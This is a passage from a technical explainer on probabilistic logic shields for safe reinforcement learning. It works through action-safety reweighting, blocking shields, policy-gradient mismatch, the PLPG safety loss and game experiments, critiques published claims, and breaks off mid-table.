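The final addition is correct because the agent takes only one action. In the same circuit, setting the input for "left" to 1 and the other action inputs to 0 gives 0.2, the action safety of moving left. The same procedure gives 0.9 for moving right and 1 for doing nothing. When the ghosts move, the sensor readings at the inputs change, but the circuit doesn't, so ProbLog has to compile the program only once and the shield can use the circuit in every state.

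### Why compiling is hard and evaluating is easy

Computing the probability of a query is *#P-complete* in general, meaning it is as hard as counting how many truth assignments make a formula true. For example, if a program has n facts, each with probability 0.5, every world has probability 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the probability of a query by 2ⁿ gives the number of worlds in which it is true. Nobody knows a method that does this counting quickly for every formula.

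Most of this difficulty comes from compilation. Making alternatives exclusive can require splitting them into many cases, and Yang and colleagues note that the circuit's size is generally exponential in the number of facts, annotated disjunctions and rules. Evaluating the compiled circuit takes one pass through its operations, so the time grows only in proportion to its size. A large circuit is still slow to use because the shield has to evaluate it at every step.

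Small shields avoid the problem. For a version of Pacman with four ghost sensors, compilation took 0.29 seconds and evaluation took 0.01 seconds. But circuits grow steeply if the shield has to look several steps ahead.

### Derivatives from the same circuit

A circuit made of additions and multiplications also has derivatives, which show how much the result changes when an input changes slightly. Manhaeve and colleagues compute them by having each part of the circuit carry two numbers, a value and its derivative. The rules for combining them are those of ordinary calculus:

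(a, a′) + (b, b′) = (a + b, a′ + b′)

(a, a′) × (b, b′) = (ab, a′b + ab′)

In the ghost example, we can differentiate with respect to the probability of a ghost on the left. The input "no ghost on the left" has the pair (0.2, −1), because its probability falls by as much as the ghost's rises. The input "move left" has the pair (0.6, 0), because it doesn't depend on the ghost. Their product is (0.12, −0.6). Adding the other terms, which don't depend on this ghost, gives (0.5, −0.6). If the probability of the ghost falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the probability of being safe rises by 0.06.

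The chain rule extends these derivatives to the neural networks' parameters, showing how each parameter affects the result. In the digit example, the network can therefore learn to read digits from training data that contains only pairs of images and their sums. In a shield, the same calculation shows how to change the policy network to make the agent safer.

Rounding would break this connection. Lowering a reading from 0.8 to 0.7 has no effect on a shield that rounds both to 1, so the derivative is zero. At 0.5 the rounded value jumps, so it has no derivative there.

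### Uncertainty inside and outside the program

The program can express uncertainty about what is there, through the sensor readings, and about what an action will do, through the rules. In a harder version of the grid with fires, the agent's moves can go wrong. When it tries to move up, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and slips to the left or right with probability 0.05 each. A designer can write this as an annotated disjunction with a body:

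`0.9::move(up); 0.05::move(left); 0.05::move(right) :- act(up).`

Similar lines cover the other directions, and a crash now depends on where the agent actually moves. With the same readings as before, the action safety of moving left falls from 0.9 to 0.875, because the agent might slip upward into the cell that is probably on fire. The action safety of moving down falls from 0.9 to 0.885.

Actions have to come from a fixed list, such as "turn left" and "turn right". Yang and colleagues leave continuous actions, such as choosing an exact steering angle, to future extensions.

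The program has no direct way to represent uncertainty about the rules themselves. The 0.9 in the first crash rule is how often accelerating toward an obstacle ends in a crash, not how sure the designer is of that number. A crash rate of 0.1 is written the same way whether it comes from 100 tests or 10,000, while a shield based on confidence intervals would be more cautious with the smaller sample.

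A designer can encode a specific doubt as a probabilistic fact. For example, `0.3::icy` could represent a 30 percent chance that the road is icy, with different crash rules for ice and dry asphalt. The program would then average over the two possibilities separately at every step, as if the road might be icy now and dry a moment later. If the road is actually icy, the shield will underestimate the danger at every step.

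This remedy also does not help against a danger the designer has overlooked. The shield that Yang and colleagues used in the racing game has two rules about driving onto the grass. Under the first, if there is grass on the left but not on the right, turning left or accelerating puts the car on the grass. The second is the mirror image. With readings of 0.9 for grass on the left and 0.1 for grass on the right, turning left has an action safety of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

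If the readings for grass on the left and right are both 1, neither rule applies, and every action has an action safety of 1. The program also has a sensor for grass in front of the car, but no rule uses it. No attribute represents the car's speed, so the action safeties are the same at any speed, even one too fast for the car to stay on the track.

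## Reweighting the agent's choices by their safety

The safety model gives each action a probability of being safe, called its action safety. The shield of Yang and colleagues multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by its action safety and rescales the results to add up to 1, so it needs no cut-off between safe and unsafe actions.

### The shielded policy

The *policy safety* of a base policy π is the average of the action safeties, weighted by how often the policy takes each action:

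P_π(safe | s) = Σ π(a|s) · P(safe | s, a).

The *shielded policy* π⁺ is

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s).

For the car at the red light, the products in the fourth column add up to a policy safety of 0.592. Dividing each product by this number gives the last column.

| Action | Base policy | Action safety | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.140 | 0.24 |
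| turn right | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.27 |
| turn left | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.16 |
| brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.17 |
| do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.17 |

The formula is Bayes' rule, which also gave the probability of a burglary after John's call. Out of 1,000 cars in this situation, about 500 would accelerate, and 140 of those would stay safe. In total, 592 cars would stay safe. The shielded policy accelerates with probability 140/592, which is the share of accelerating cars among the safe ones.

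The policy's safety rises from 0.592 to 0.763, so the probability of a crash falls from 41 to 24 percent. The car still accelerates toward a probable obstacle about a quarter of the time.

The shield makes actions that are safer than the policy's average more likely and riskier actions less likely. Chatterji and Acar (2024) write in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the shield reduces the probability of unsafe actions in proportion to their risk. This is not quite right, since turning right ends in a crash one time in five, yet its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.27 because this policy's average action is much more dangerous.

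The shield multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their safeties. The car was five times as likely to accelerate as to brake, and is now 5 × 0.28 = 1.4 times as likely. Oddly, making the turns more dangerous makes the car accelerate more often, because the probability that the turns lose goes to all the other actions. For example, if turning into an obstacle always caused a crash, the action safety would drop to 0.8 for turning left and 0.5 for turning right. The policy safety would then fall to 0.52, and accelerating would be the most likely action, with probability 0.27.

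### Why the policy safety never falls

Write p for the action safety and μ for the policy safety before shielding. The policy safety afterwards is the average of p under the new probabilities πp/μ, which is Σπp²/μ. The gain is therefore

Σπp²/μ − μ = (Σπp² − μ²) / μ.

The expression in brackets is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This is the variance of the action safeties, a measure of how widely they spread around their mean, and a variance is never negative. So the policy safety never falls, and

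gain = variance of the action safeties / their mean.

Yang and colleagues prove the inequality with Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of convex functions. Writing out the variance also gives the size of the gain. For the car, the variance is 0.101 and the gain is 0.101 / 0.592 = 0.171. In the version with more dangerous turns, the gain is 0.0828 / 0.52 = 0.159.

The result is about safety as the shield's model computes it. If the sensors or rules are wrong, the shielded car can be less safe in reality than the unshielded one.

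### When the gain is small or undefined

The shield does not improve safety when all the actions are equally unsafe. If every action has a safety of 0.1, the variance is zero, the shielded policy equals the base policy, and the agent fails nine times out of ten. Chatterji and Acar overlook this case when they state that the shielded policy is strictly safer whenever the base policy violates its shield (has a policy safety below 1). Their proof assumes that the shield always shifts some probability to safer actions, but if there are two actions and both have a safety of 0.5, neither is safer than the other.

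The gain can also be small even when a perfectly safe action is available. Suppose the car's policy assigns probability 0.99 to accelerating and 0.01 to braking. The shield reduces the probability of accelerating only to 0.965 and the probability of a crash only from 71 to 69 percent. If the base policy never takes an action, the probability of that action stays at zero, however safe it is.

When every action's risk is small, reweighting barely changes the action probabilities, even if one action is many times riskier than another. If two equally likely actions have crash probabilities of 1 percent and 0.01 percent, their safeties are 0.99 and 0.9999, so the shield changes their probabilities from 50 percent each to 49.75 and 50.25 percent. The average risk falls from 0.505 to 0.503 percent. The relative test of Jansen and colleagues, with δ = 0.05, would block the riskier action because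 it is 100 times as dangerous as the other.

Reweighting therefore does not limit absolute risk. Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that it improves safety only in expectation and does not guarantee it at each step. The gains in individual states also may not add up over an episode, because the formula covers only the next action. For this reason, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to whole manoeuvres.

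Reweighting also changes policies whose risk is already acceptable, because it leaves a policy unchanged only if all the actions the policy takes are equally safe. By contrast, the optimistic shield in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* never changes a policy that is within the risk limit.

If every action the policy takes has a safety of 0, the policy safety is also 0, and the formula divides by zero. The designer has to add a fallback for this case, as with a blocking shield that finds no allowed action. When the policy safety is just above 0, the formula gives a result, but one that is very sensitive to errors. For example, two equally likely actions with safeties of 0.001 and 0.002 get new probabilities of one third and two thirds. Raising the first safety by 0.001 would make the probabilities equal again, and the agent is almost certain to come to harm in both cases.

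### Blocking as a special case

If every action safety is 0 or 1, the formula gives unsafe actions a probability of zero and rescales the rest, as an action mask does. The car at the pedestrian crossing drove with probability 0.6, waited with 0.3 and turned with 0.1. With safeties of 0, 1 and 1, the policy safety is 0.4, and the shielded policy gives 0, 0.75 and 0.25, the same numbers as the mask. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the gain formula gives an increase of 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6, which raises the policy safety from 0.4 to 1.

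An agent can also sample from the shielded policy by rejection. It draws an action from its base policy, the shield accepts the action with probability equal to its safety, and the agent draws again after each rejection. For the car at the red light, this takes 1/0.592, or about 1.7, draws on average. When every action's safety is 0 or 1, this procedure matches Yang and colleagues' description of a conventional rejection-based shield, in which the agent keeps sampling until the shield accepts an action. They call this sampling inefficient, and their own shield avoids it by computing the new probabilities directly.

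Chatterji and Acar prove that if the sensor readings are certain and the rules contain no probabilities, every action's safety is 0 or 1, so a probabilistic shield becomes a blocking one. The car's program doesn't meet the second condition because its crash rule contains a probability of 0.9. Even if the sensor reading is certain that there is an obstacle in front, accelerating has a safety of 0.1, and the shielded car still accelerates 10 percent of the time. To prevent this, a designer has to write a crash rule without the 0.9.

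### Adding a penalty to each score

A policy network usually outputs a score z for each action, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Multiplying exp(z_a) by the action safety p_a is the same as adding the logarithm of p_a to the score, because

exp(z_a) · p_a = exp(z_a + ln p_a).

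The shielded policy is the softmax of the scores z_a + ln p_a. A perfectly safe action keeps its score, since ln 1 = 0. Turning left loses 0.08, turning right 0.22 and accelerating 1.27. As an action's safety p_a approaches 0, ln p_a approaches minus infinity, and the probability of choosing that action goes to 0.

Programmers already implement masks in nearly this way. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual method, which replaces a forbidden action's score with a large negative number such as −100,000,000. In the paper's example, four actions have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. Masking one reduces its probability to practically zero and raises the others to 0.33. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) uses the same technique to keep invalid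 choices out of a factory schedule.

Reweighting subtracts a penalty from the network's score instead of overwriting the score as a mask does, so the network can cancel the penalty by producing a higher score. Raising the score for accelerating by 1.27 offsets its penalty and returns its probability to slightly more than one half. Training can push the network to do this if accelerating earns reward. Even an action with a one-in-a-million chance of being safe has only 13.8 points subtracted from its score.

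### Applying the shield more than once

A designer who finds the shield too weak can feed the shielded policy back into it. Each pass multiplies by the action safeties again, so after k passes the probability of an action is proportional to π(a|s) · pᵏ, and its score has changed by k · ln p. For the car:

| Passes | Accelerate | Turn right | Turn left | Brake | Do nothing | Policy safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
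| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.592 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.763 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.866 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.943 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.991 |

The policy's safety rises or stays the same with every pass, because the proof applies to each one. In the limit, all the probability goes to the safest actions that the base policy might take. If several are equally safe, their probabilities keep their original proportions, so the car brakes half the time and does nothing the other half.

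Increasing the number of passes, k, gives safety more weight relative to the agent's preferences, and k doesn't have to be a whole number. But only the first pass has a simple meaning as a probability. Five passes give the policy conditioned on the same action being safe in five independent trials, even though the car takes that action only once.

### Thresholds and the safest action

Two other rules could use the same action safeties. A *threshold* shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A *safest-action* shield allows only the actions with the highest safety.

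| Rule | Accelerate | Turn right | Turn left | Brake | Do nothing | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Threshold, at most 25% risk | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Threshold, at most 10% risk | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Safest actions only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Reweighting is the least safe of these rules according to the safety model's own risk estimates. A threshold of 10 percent guarantees that the next action's estimated risk is at most 10 percent, whatever the base policy prefers. A threshold is the better choice if the safety model is accurate, the harm is serious, and some action usually meets the limit.

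Pranger and Könighofer tested threshold shields in a slippery grid world with lava, using limits of 0.01 and 0.001 on the risk of ever falling in. The limit determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and committed few violations. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

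Thresholds work less well when many estimates lie close to the limit. Turning left into an obstacle causes a crash 40 percent of the time, so a 10 percent limit on crash risk blocks the turn when the sensor reading exceeds 0.25. The car can turn left freely at 0.24 but is forbidden to at 0.26. With reweighting, the same change only lowers the action safety from 0.904 to 0.896. This smooth response also lets an agent learn through the shield.

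A threshold shield also needs a fallback for states where no action meets the limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows all actions whose safety is within a margin κ of the safest action's. If the three safest actions have safety values of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.30 and κ is 0.05, the agent may choose between the first two. Reweighting would also leave the third action possible.

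Always taking the safest action suits an emergency, when no action is acceptable and the task no longer matters. As a permanent rule, it would usually stop the agent from doing its job. The car would brake or do nothing at every light with an obstacle nearby, and a parked car would never set off. The rule also makes the agent act on differences in safety that are too small to be reliable. If two actions have safeties of 0.951 and 0.950, the agent always takes the first, even if the second earns far more reward and the estimates are accurate only to within 0.05.

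*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) compares a soft and a hard rule that use the same estimates. The agents have a budget for harm in each episode, and a neural network predicts the future cost of each action. The soft rule multiplies an action's weight by exp(−x), where x is the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. With 5 units left, an action with a predicted cost of 7 keeps 14 percent of its weight, and one with a predicted cost of 4 keeps all of it. The hard rule discards every action whose predicted cost is over budget. If all of them are, it chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost.

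In most of the five test environments, the two rules achieved similar rewards and costs. The hard rule reduced costs only slightly and inconsistently. Kwon and colleagues chose the soft rule because it keeps more actions possible and doesn't depend on a sharp cut-off, which a small prediction error could push an action across. Its drawback is that it can loosen their bound on how far an episode can exceed its budget. At every step, the bound grows by the *selection gap*, the difference between the predicted cost of the chosen action and that of the lowest-cost action. The gap is zero for an agent that always takes the lowest-cost action, but under the soft rule the gaps can add up over the episode.

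## Training an agent through its shield

The previous section assumed a fixed base policy. During training, the base policy changes with every update, and the shield affects what the agent learns as well as what it does. A training algorithm that ignores the shield can update the policy incorrectly in response to the agent's actions.

### Updating the wrong policy

With a pedestrian on the crossing, a blocking shield changes the car's probabilities of driving, waiting and turning from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose the car then waits. The policy gradient multiplies the advantage of waiting by the gradient of ln π(a|s). For a softmax policy, the derivative with respect to an action's score is 1 minus the action's probability if the agent took it, and minus its probability if not. The result depends on which probabilities the algorithm uses:

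| Change in score per unit of advantage | drive | wait | turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the base policy | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Using the shielded policy | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The second row is correct because the car acted with those probabilities. The first row wrongly assumes that the car could have driven. Its update makes driving less likely if waiting turns out well and more likely if waiting turns out badly, even though the car never tried driving.

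The shielded policy π⁺ chooses the actions, but the algorithm averages ∇ ln π(a|s) · Â, where π is the base policy. Yang and colleagues call this a *policy mismatch* and describe it as common practice with blocking shields and a known cause of suboptimal policies. Learning about one policy from the actions of another requires the acting policy to try every action the first might take, and a blocking shield prevents this.

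The damage depends on how accurately the agent estimates advantages. The two gradients are related by

∇ ln π⁺(a|s) = ∇ ln π(a|s) − ∇ ln P_π(safe|s).

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it contributes nothing on average if the advantages average zero under the shielded policy. Exact advantages do. For example, if waiting has an advantage of +1 and turning −3, both rules change the scores on average by 0 for driving, +0.75 for waiting and −0.75 for turning. In practice, estimated advantages may not average zero, and PPO takes many steps on each batch. With a mismatch, PPO also uses the wrong policy's probability ratios.

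A wrong score for driving does no harm at this crossing while the shield blocks driving, but the same network computes the scores in every other state, so the error can affect those too. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes this kind of effect in agents trained without a mask, where updates to invalid actions in visited states suppress valid actions in unvisited ones.

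Huang and Ontañón measured the effect of the mismatch in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. They used PPO to train agents to harvest resources on maps of four sizes. All the agents used a mask to choose actions, but some computed the update from the unmasked policy. The table shows the share of training that the agents needed to reach a return of 40, averaged over four runs.

| Map size | Correct update | Mismatched update |
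|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| 10 × 10 | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| 16 × 16 | 11.5% | 30.6% |
| 24 × 24 | 18.4% | 49.1% |

The mismatched updates also changed the policy much more abruptly, but they did not always lead to worse results. On the smallest map, the agents with the mismatch learned to harvest additional resources on the far side and ended with a return of 59.6, compared with 40 for the others. In the much harder full game, *Gym-μRTS* (2021) found the correct update clearly better.

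### Two ways to remove the mismatch

One remedy is to treat the shield as part of the environment. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called VSRL. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, VSRL executes a randomly chosen safe one, but the learning algorithm still records the proposed action. For the agent, proposing to drive at an occupied crossing then sometimes results in waiting and sometimes in turning. If waiting is better than turning, the agent earns more reward by proposing to wait, so it has a reason to stop proposing to drive.

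The modified environment is an ordinary MDP, so any convergence guarantee the learning algorithm has still applies. Hunt and colleagues prove that the best policy in this environment corresponds to the best safe policy in the original one. In four simulated tasks, PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training (medians over at least four runs), while VSRL took none and earned about as much reward or more. VSRL needed a correct model of the safety-relevant dynamics and an object detector with a known maximum error.

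The other remedy is to treat the shield as part of the policy. The algorithm then uses the shielded policy's probabilities throughout, which gives the *shielded policy gradient*:

average of ∇ ln π⁺(a|s) · Â, with actions drawn from π⁺.

In PPO, the probability ratios must also come from π⁺. Yang and colleagues overstate the case when they say that blocking shields cannot use this gradient formula because these shields are not differentiable. The formula only requires derivatives with respect to the policy network's parameters, and a mask leaves those intact. Huang and Ontañón had already proved in 2020 that a masked policy has a valid policy gradient. Rounding does remove the derivatives with respect to the sensor readings, but the agents in Yang and colleagues' experiments did not need those, because the sensor networks stayed fixed while the agents learned.

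### How reward can override the shield

The shielded policy is the softmax of the scores z_a + ln p_a, where p_a is the safety of action a. Training changes z_a, while ln p_a stays fixed for given sensor readings and rules. On average, the shielded gradient changes the score of an action by

π⁺(a|s) · A(a),

where A(a) is the action's true advantage. This is positive for every action that has a positive advantage and a safety above 0. If accelerating at the red light earns more than the alternatives, training therefore keeps raising its score and eventually cancels the shield's penalty.

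If every action has a safety above 0, the shielded policy can still equal any target policy σ that gives each action some probability. The network only has to make its base policy proportional to σ(a|s) / p_a. A reward-seeking agent with a flexible enough network can therefore end up behaving as it would have without a shield. The shield makes the agent safer at the start of training and may slow this change, but it permanently rules out only actions with a safety of exactly 0.

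This problem arises in practice when sensors are uncertain, because a neural network rarely outputs a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Even an action that almost certainly leads into a fire therefore has a safety slightly above 0.

### The safety loss

Yang and colleagues therefore add a *safety loss*,

−ln P_π⁺(safe|s),

where P_π⁺(safe|s) is the policy safety of the shielded policy. The loss is 0 for a completely safe policy. For the car at the red light, whose shielded policy has a safety of 0.763, it is 0.27, and at a safety of 0.1 it would be 2.3.

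*Probabilistic logic policy gradient* (PLPG) combines the two parts:

average over π⁺ of [ Â · ∇ ln π⁺(a|s) + α · ∇ ln P_π⁺(safe|s) ].

The weight α ≥ 0 sets the importance of the safety loss. Both versions of the paper have a minus sign before α, but the agent follows the gradient upward, so a minus sign would make the policy less safe. The sign has to be plus for the loss to work as the paper describes.

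The safety term changes the score of action a by

α · π⁺(a|s) · (p_a − m) / m,

where m is the safety of the shielded policy. Actions that are safer than this average gain and riskier ones lose. With α = 1, the scores at the red light change by:

| accelerate | turn right | turn left | brake | do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.150 | +0.013 | +0.032 | +0.052 | +0.052 |

The car does not have to try any of these actions first, because the program computes the safety of each one. Yang and colleagues consider this a major advantage over blocking shields, whose agents learn only from accepted actions. But an action with a safety of exactly 0 has a shielded probability of 0, so neither part of the formula changes its score in that state.

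The safety loss is still a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. Suppose the car can only accelerate, with a safety of 0.28, or brake, with a safety of 1, and accelerating earns r more reward. If x is the shielded policy's probability of accelerating, PLPG in this one-step problem maximises

r · x + α · ln(1 − 0.72x).

With α = 1, the best policy never accelerates if r is below 0.72 and always does if r is above 2.57. Between these values it randomises. At r = 1, it accelerates 39 percent of the time, with a crash probability of 28 percent. Like the crash penalty for the parcel drone, α has to be chosen to suit the size of the rewards, and it does not set a limit on risk.

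### What the convergence claim requires

Yang and colleagues state that PLPG converges to an optimal policy if it has perfect safety information in all states. They argue that PLPG then reduces to the shielded policy gradient, which has the form of an ordinary policy gradient and therefore converges by the policy gradient theorem.

The reduction is correct if every action's safety is 0 or 1 and some safe action is always available. The shielded policy then has a safety of 1, so the safety loss is zero. If the rules contain probabilities, as the crash rule for the car at the red light does, the safety loss can remain even with perfect sensors, and the claim then does not apply.

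The appeal to the policy gradient theorem is weaker, because the theorem gives a formula for the direction in which the expected return rises fastest but does not establish that following it leads to the best policy. With accurate estimates and suitable step sizes, the search approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which for a neural network may be only a local optimum. Researchers have proved stronger results for softmax policies, mainly for simple ones that store a separate score for each action in each state. PPO also departs from the plain gradient because it uses clipping and reuses data.

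Yang and colleagues make a more modest claim in their abstract, that PLPG has the same convergence guarantees as other policy gradient methods. This holds for the shielded gradient because the shielded policy is an ordinary policy that depends smoothly on the network's parameters. It is not obvious that the guarantees still hold once the safety loss is active. That loss makes the agent choose safer actions in the states it visits, but does not reward actions for leading to states with safer options. The sum of the shielded gradient and the safety loss gradient is therefore not, in general, the gradient of a single long-term objective.

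In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues aimed to find the best of the completely safe policies. In the published version, they instead aim to maximise a weighted sum of safety and return, which describes their formula better.

### Removing the shield after training

Training an agent through its shield makes the shielded policy good, but the base policy may be much worse. Suppose a trained car with a shield accelerates toward a probable obstacle 5 percent of the time and otherwise brakes. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating, so the base policy must accelerate 16 percent of the time to produce that 5 percent. Removing the shield would raise the probability of a crash from 3.6 to 11.4 percent.

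The effect can be larger with a mask, because the agent learns nothing about an action in states where the mask blocks it. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a correctly implemented mask and then tested them without it. The average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. On the 16 × 16 map, the agents tried to command a unit that wasn't there about 165 times per episode, out of at most 200 actions.

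These agents still did far better than agents trained without a mask and penalised for invalid actions, whose average return was at most 1 on the three larger maps. Some of the useful behaviour therefore survived without the mask. Removing the mask would be riskier in a car, where an invalid action could cause a crash rather than just waste a turn as it does in μRTS.

### Experiments in three games

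Yang and colleagues tested PLPG in three games, each in an easier and a harder version. All agents saw the games as small greyscale images and chose from five actions.

- In *Stars*, the agent collects stars on a 15 by 15 grid with stationary fires. It earns 1 for each star and 10 for finding them all, and pays 0.1 for each action. Entering a fire ends the episode. In the harder version, moves sometimes go sideways.
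- *Pacman* has the same rewards, but the fires are ghosts that move. The easier version has one ghost and the harder version two. The shield looks two steps ahead.
- In *Car Racing*, the agent has to complete a lap without driving onto the grass. The reward includes no penalty for grass, so only the shield and the safety loss discourage it. The harder version has a curlier track.

The experiments compared PLPG with three other agents. The first was plain PPO without safety sensors. The second, called VSRL, had a blocking shield with the same sensors and rules as PLPG. The third, ε-VSRL, was a variant of VSRL that accepted any action with a small probability ε, to make it less dependent on faulty sensors.

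Their VSRL draws actions from the base policy until the shield accepts one, whereas the original, by Hunt and colleagues, substitutes a random safe action outside the agent. Hunt and colleagues had warned that sampling from the agent's safe actions with rescaled probabilities might interfere with training. Hunt and colleagues' safety proof also assumes that a safe action is always available after safe behaviour, which a few local sensors cannot ensure. The results below are therefore evidence about a simple blocking shield with a mismatch, not the original VSRL.

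Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, with five random seeds. The researchers counted all violations from the start of training and scaled the totals to a range from 0 to 1. In the easier version of Stars, 1 corresponds to 15,000 violations, so PPO's score of 0.90 means about 13,500. Returns are averages over the last 100 episodes, scaled in the same way. "Noisy" sensors are the image-recognition networks described earlier, which are more than 99 percent accurate. The means in this and later tables are recalculated from the published scores.

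| Violations | PPO | VSRL, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect sensors | VSRL, noisy | ε-VSRL, noisy | PLPG, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, easier | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars, harder | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, easier | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, harder | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, easier | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
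| Car Racing, harder | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| **Mean violations** | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| **Mean return** | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

In every setting, PLPG had the fewest violations or came within 0.01 of the fewest, without lowering average return. It was far from safe in Pacman, though, where it committed at least around two thirds as many violations as PPO.

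In Car Racing, the blocking shield increased violations. With perfect sensors, VSRL averaged 0.76, compared with 0.58 for PPO. Yang and colleagues point out that the sensors do not capture the car's speed and inertia, so an action that the shield accepts can still take the car onto the grass. They argue that an agent in this situation must be able to act slightly unsafely to learn.

### Recomputing the headline figures

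Yang and colleagues summarise these results as percentages. Most of the percentages for returns are differences between the mean scores, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Their figures for violations are harder to explain:

| PLPG compared with | Published | Difference in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations: PPO, perfect sensors | 50.2% lower | 44.2 | 56.6% |
| Violations: VSRL, perfect sensors | 25.7% lower | 23.7 | 41.2% |
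| Violations: PPO, noisy sensors | 51.3% lower | 45.5 | 58.3% |
| Violations: VSRL, noisy sensors | 24.5% lower | 22.7 | 41.1% |
| Violations: ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | 13.5% lower | 13.2 | 28.8% |
| Return: PPO, perfect sensors | 0.5% higher | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Return: VSRL, perfect sensors | 4.8% higher | 4.8 | 8.1% |
| Return: PPO, noisy sensors | 4.5% higher | 4.5 | 7.0% |
| Return: VSRL, noisy sensors | 6.5% higher | 6.5 | 10.5% |
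| Return: ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | 6.7% higher | 2.7 | 4.1% |

The last return figure may be a misprint for 2.7. Otherwise, the published percentages understate PLPG's relative advantage. The reported 18 percent increase in violations with VSRL over PPO in Car Racing is also a difference in points, and the relative increase is 31 percent. All of these averages depend on the ranges the researchers chose for scaling each game, so the results for individual games are more informative.

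### Where the improvement comes from

VSRL had slightly fewer violations with rounded noisy readings than with perfect ones (0.55 compared with 0.58), although Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding the sensor readings harms safety. PLPG's lead over VSRL was about as large with perfect sensors as with noisy ones. With sensors this accurate, most of PLPG's advantage must come from something other than its use of uncertain readings.

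The researchers also trained agents with only one of PLPG's two gradients. The agent with only the safety gradient must have learned from reward in some way too, because it achieved the highest return of all agents in the easier version of Car Racing with perfect sensors. These are the means over the six settings, with VSRL for comparison:

| Agent | Violations, perfect sensors | Return, perfect sensors | Violations, noisy | Return, noisy |
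|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSRL | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Safety gradient only | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Shielded policy gradient only | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Both (PLPG) | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.68 |

With perfect sensors, the agent with only the shielded gradient got a higher return than VSRL in all six settings and never had more violations. The paper's clearest evidence that the mismatch matters comes from Car Racing. The rules there contain no probabilities, so the two shields turn the same base policy into the same shielded policy, and the agents differ only in how they learn. Correcting the update reduced violations from 0.76 to 0.45 and raised the return from 0.65 to 0.84.

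The easier version of Stars shows how reward can override a shield. With perfect sensors, the agent trained with only the shielded gradient had a violation score of 0.00. With noisy sensors, the agent's violation score was 0.29 and its return was 0.95, the highest of any agent in that setting. Adding the safety loss reduced the violation score to 0.01 and the return to 0.74.

One result in Car Racing doesn't fit the theory. With perfect sensors, every action has a safety of 0 or 1 and braking is always safe, so the safety loss should be zero and have no effect. Yet adding it reduced violations from 0.58 to 0.21 on the smoother track and from 0.32 to 0.17 on the curvier one. The software may have computed the loss from the base policy, whose safety can be below 1, or five seeds may have been too few to rule out chance.

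The tests of ε suggest that chance played a large role in this game. On the curlier track, the violation score was 0.57 at ε = 0.1, 0.95 at ε = 0.2 and 0.45 at ε = 0.5. A smooth effect of ε would be unlikely to produce such jumps.

### Choosing α

With noisy sensors, the researchers tried five values of α. The means over the six settings are:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
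| Violations | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
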